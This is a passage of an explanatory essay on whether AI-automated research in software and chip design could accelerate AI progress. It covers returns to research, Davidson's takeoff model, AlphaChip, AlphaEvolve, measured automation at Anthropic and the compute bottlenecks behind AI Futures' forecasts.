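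For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical r of about 5 and reduces it to 3, because thinking makes up perhaps 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research. It then doubles this to 6, because better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies. Finally, it lowers the estimate to about 4 because easy improvements run out, and slightly further to account for approaching limits. Little data supports these adjustments, but they would have to be very wrong to bring r below 1.

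Loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose that software efficiency rises with cumulative research to the power 0.7, and chip quality rises with it to the power 0.6. The AI workforce depends on their product, so it rises with research to the power 1.3. Because that exponent is above 1, progress accelerates. Forethought accordingly puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. But r measures only how much improvement a given amount of research brings. A loop with an r of 4 that needs a new factory for each round can still be slower for years than one with an r of 1.2 that needs only a training run.

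### Davidson's model of the takeoff

Davidson (2023) had used the same reasoning in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first.

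*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that Davidson combined Cotra's biological anchors with economists' models of automation. The calculation repeats a cycle:

1. Spending, chips and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do, including research tasks.
3. Automated tasks add to the research on chips and on algorithms, and to the output of the economy.
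4. The returns to research determine how much chips and algorithms improve, and the cycle begins again with better ones.

Hardware and software each have their own r in step 4. With a higher r, the same extra research produces more progress, so the rest of the 10,000-fold gap closes sooner.

Davidson expected the transition to take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as the previous section assumed, the 10,000-fold gap would close in ln(10,000) / ln(15) = 3.4 years without any help from AI, so a three-year transition no longer requires much acceleration. The size of the gap is harder to defend, because neither of the systems being compared exists and nobody can measure the difference in compute between them.

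*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the loops more generally. In its model economy, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. As with Yudkowsky's equation for engineers who run on chips, the infinity is a result of the equations and can't be a literal forecast.

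### What AI has contributed to chip design

AI already does some chip design work, and the best-known examples are Google's. A chip contains large ready-made blocks, mostly memories, called macros. Their positions determine where the standard cells can go and how long the wires must be. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in the journal *Nature* a program, later named AlphaChip, that places macros on a grid one at a time. Other software then fills in the standard cells, and the program gets a score based on estimated wire length, crowding and density. It trains on many layouts and can apply what it learned to a new chip. Google's team said the program took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took engineers months.

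Google used the program for its own AI chips, the TPUs. The program laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2 per cent shorter than in the engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter.

Other researchers doubted that learning was responsible. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from the paper and the code Google had released. In their tests, commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. The chip designer Igor Markov published similar criticism. Google's team replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated the paper and did not retract it.

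The dispute is hard to settle because Google's chip designs are secret and the critics had to use public ones. Three generations of TPUs show that AlphaChip's layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that it beats the best conventional tools. That comparison matters more for the feedback loop, because conventional tools were improving anyway.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google adopted the simpler circuit for an upcoming TPU after engineers checked it. It also increased the speed of one kernel, a small program that runs a single operation on the chip, by 23 per cent, which cut the training time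 of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. Its improved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

The two figures for the kernel show how the unimproved parts of a system limit the overall gain. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19 per cent, of its own running time. If this cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel took up about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" wherever AI improves some parts of a system and not others.

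Neither system has demonstrably shortened the interval between chip generations. Google announced new TPU generations in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the interval shrank while AlphaChip was in use. But Nvidia also moved from a two-year to a one-year schedule in this period, and demand for AI chips gave both companies a simpler reason to hurry. Placing macros is one stage of a project that lasts years, and doing it faster does not speed up verification, mask-making or manufacture. Transistor density depends on the manufacturing process, and the interval between new processes is not getting shorter on imec's roadmap. So far AI has improved chips by a few per cent within each generation.

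### How much research AI does at the laboratories

AI companies have automated much more of their own work. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors until 2025. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report from the company's figures that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

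These shares are a poor guide to speed. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and people did the rest as before, the whole would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. At 80 per cent it would go at most 5 times as fast, but writing code is only part of research, and some of the AI's code may be code that nobody would otherwise have written. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration, a result one would expect from this arithmetic.

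*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like adding more automated researchers. But as long as people still have to do some essential tasks, adding more helps less and less, and progress depends on AI learning to do those tasks.

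Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is:

return to research × gain in research from capability × gain in capability from algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity. They set the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability by Epoch AI's index, in which one point is roughly the difference between two successive versions of Claude Opus. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

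They then estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. The economists conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

The survey figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and in an earlier METR experiment AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the cost, as one estimate of model development suggests, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies total research by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and each point of the index adds only 3 per cent.

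The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grew 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and inputs still tripled, the return to research would be ln(10) / ln(3) = 2.1. The threshold would then fall to 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9 per cent. But inputs may have more than tripled each year, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which of several poorly measured numbers one accepts. In a METR research note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

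Direct tests of AI as a researcher give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they fail most of the complex debugging tasks.

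METR ran a test closer to real algorithmic progress, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further one per cent took about 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy a speedup of about four per cent, but the models' contributions were small. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, extrapolating from an early burst of AI improvements will overestimate what the next generation of agents will find, unless those agents can make harder improvements.

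### Whether software can run ahead of chips

The main objection to a fast software loop is that researchers need chips to test ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest into experiments. Chan and colleagues think that one company's present chips could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs. But those chips would be unavailable for experiments, and each AI researcher would have only a tiny share of the remaining ones.

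How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research output is labour^0.5 × compute^0.5. Then a millionfold increase in labour with the same chips raises output only 1,000-fold, and an r of 1.5 for all inputs together becomes 0.75 for labour alone, which is too low for acceleration. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute to test, more labour would add nothing once all the chips were in use.

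Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the relation from the spending of AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on how large experiments must be to be useful. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data imply that software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, an explosion remains possible. Alex Paino's remark that many ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale supports the pessimistic view. But researchers already predict the results of some large runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do so for more kinds of ideas.

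The objection is weaker if the number of chips stops growing, because the largest possible training run then stops growing too, and so does the computing power needed to test an idea at that scale. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train an experimental model of a given quality. The developer can still run only a limited number of large tests a year, but that number doesn't fall. AI researchers would then help mainly by choosing tests better, so a score of 64 per cent against human judgement matters more than how many copies of them a company can run.

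Gundlach's evidence raises a separate difficulty, since the best algorithms so far have paid off mainly on larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. But the economists point out that researchers may have found algorithms that need more compute because they expected compute to keep growing. If chips became the constraint, people and AI systems would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work well with the compute they have, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

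Training time is another limit. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it, but the gains may shrink each time.

Better software can also increase the supply of chips, because more capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this financial loop in their fuller model. It is slower than the software loop because memory, packaging and power take time to expand. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a 60 per cent chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one through software improvements alone. The evidence on experiments is too thin to support either so definite a figure or the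 claim that limited compute will stop the software loop early.

### Why AI Futures' dates depend on automation

The AI Futures Project's forecasts rely heavily on the software loop. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The accompanying compute forecast projects that the world's AI computing power will grow 2.25× a year, with 1.35× from better chips and 1.65× from more chips. Over the nine months between the two milestones, better chips would add a factor of 1.35^0.75, or 1.25. Nearly everything that happens in those months depends on automated research, which speeds up algorithmic progress from about four times its normal rate to a year's worth every week.

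The group's later revisions support this. When it rebuilt its model in December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by several years, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The outlook for chips had little to do with the change. The new model also separates coding from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, so an automated coder doesn't immediately set off an intelligence explosion.

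The table shows why, with a simplified calculation of the months needed to close Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute using the previous section's growth rates for spending, chips and algorithms.

| Speed of algorithmic progress | With better chips | Without better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40.8 months | 45.2 months |
| Twice normal | 29.0 months | 31.2 months |
| Five times normal | 15.6 months | 16.2 months |

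Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress shortens the forecast by almost a year. Stopping all improvement in chips lengthens it by about four months if algorithms progress at their normal speed, but by less than three weeks at five times that speed, because faster research leaves chips less time to improve before the forecast ends.

This holds only if the speed-up doesn't depend on new chips. If algorithms can get five times faster only when experimental compute also grows, a shortage of chips would limit progress to what the first row of the table shows. It would matter little whether the extra compute came from better chips or more chips, and over such a short period nearly all of it would come from buying more.
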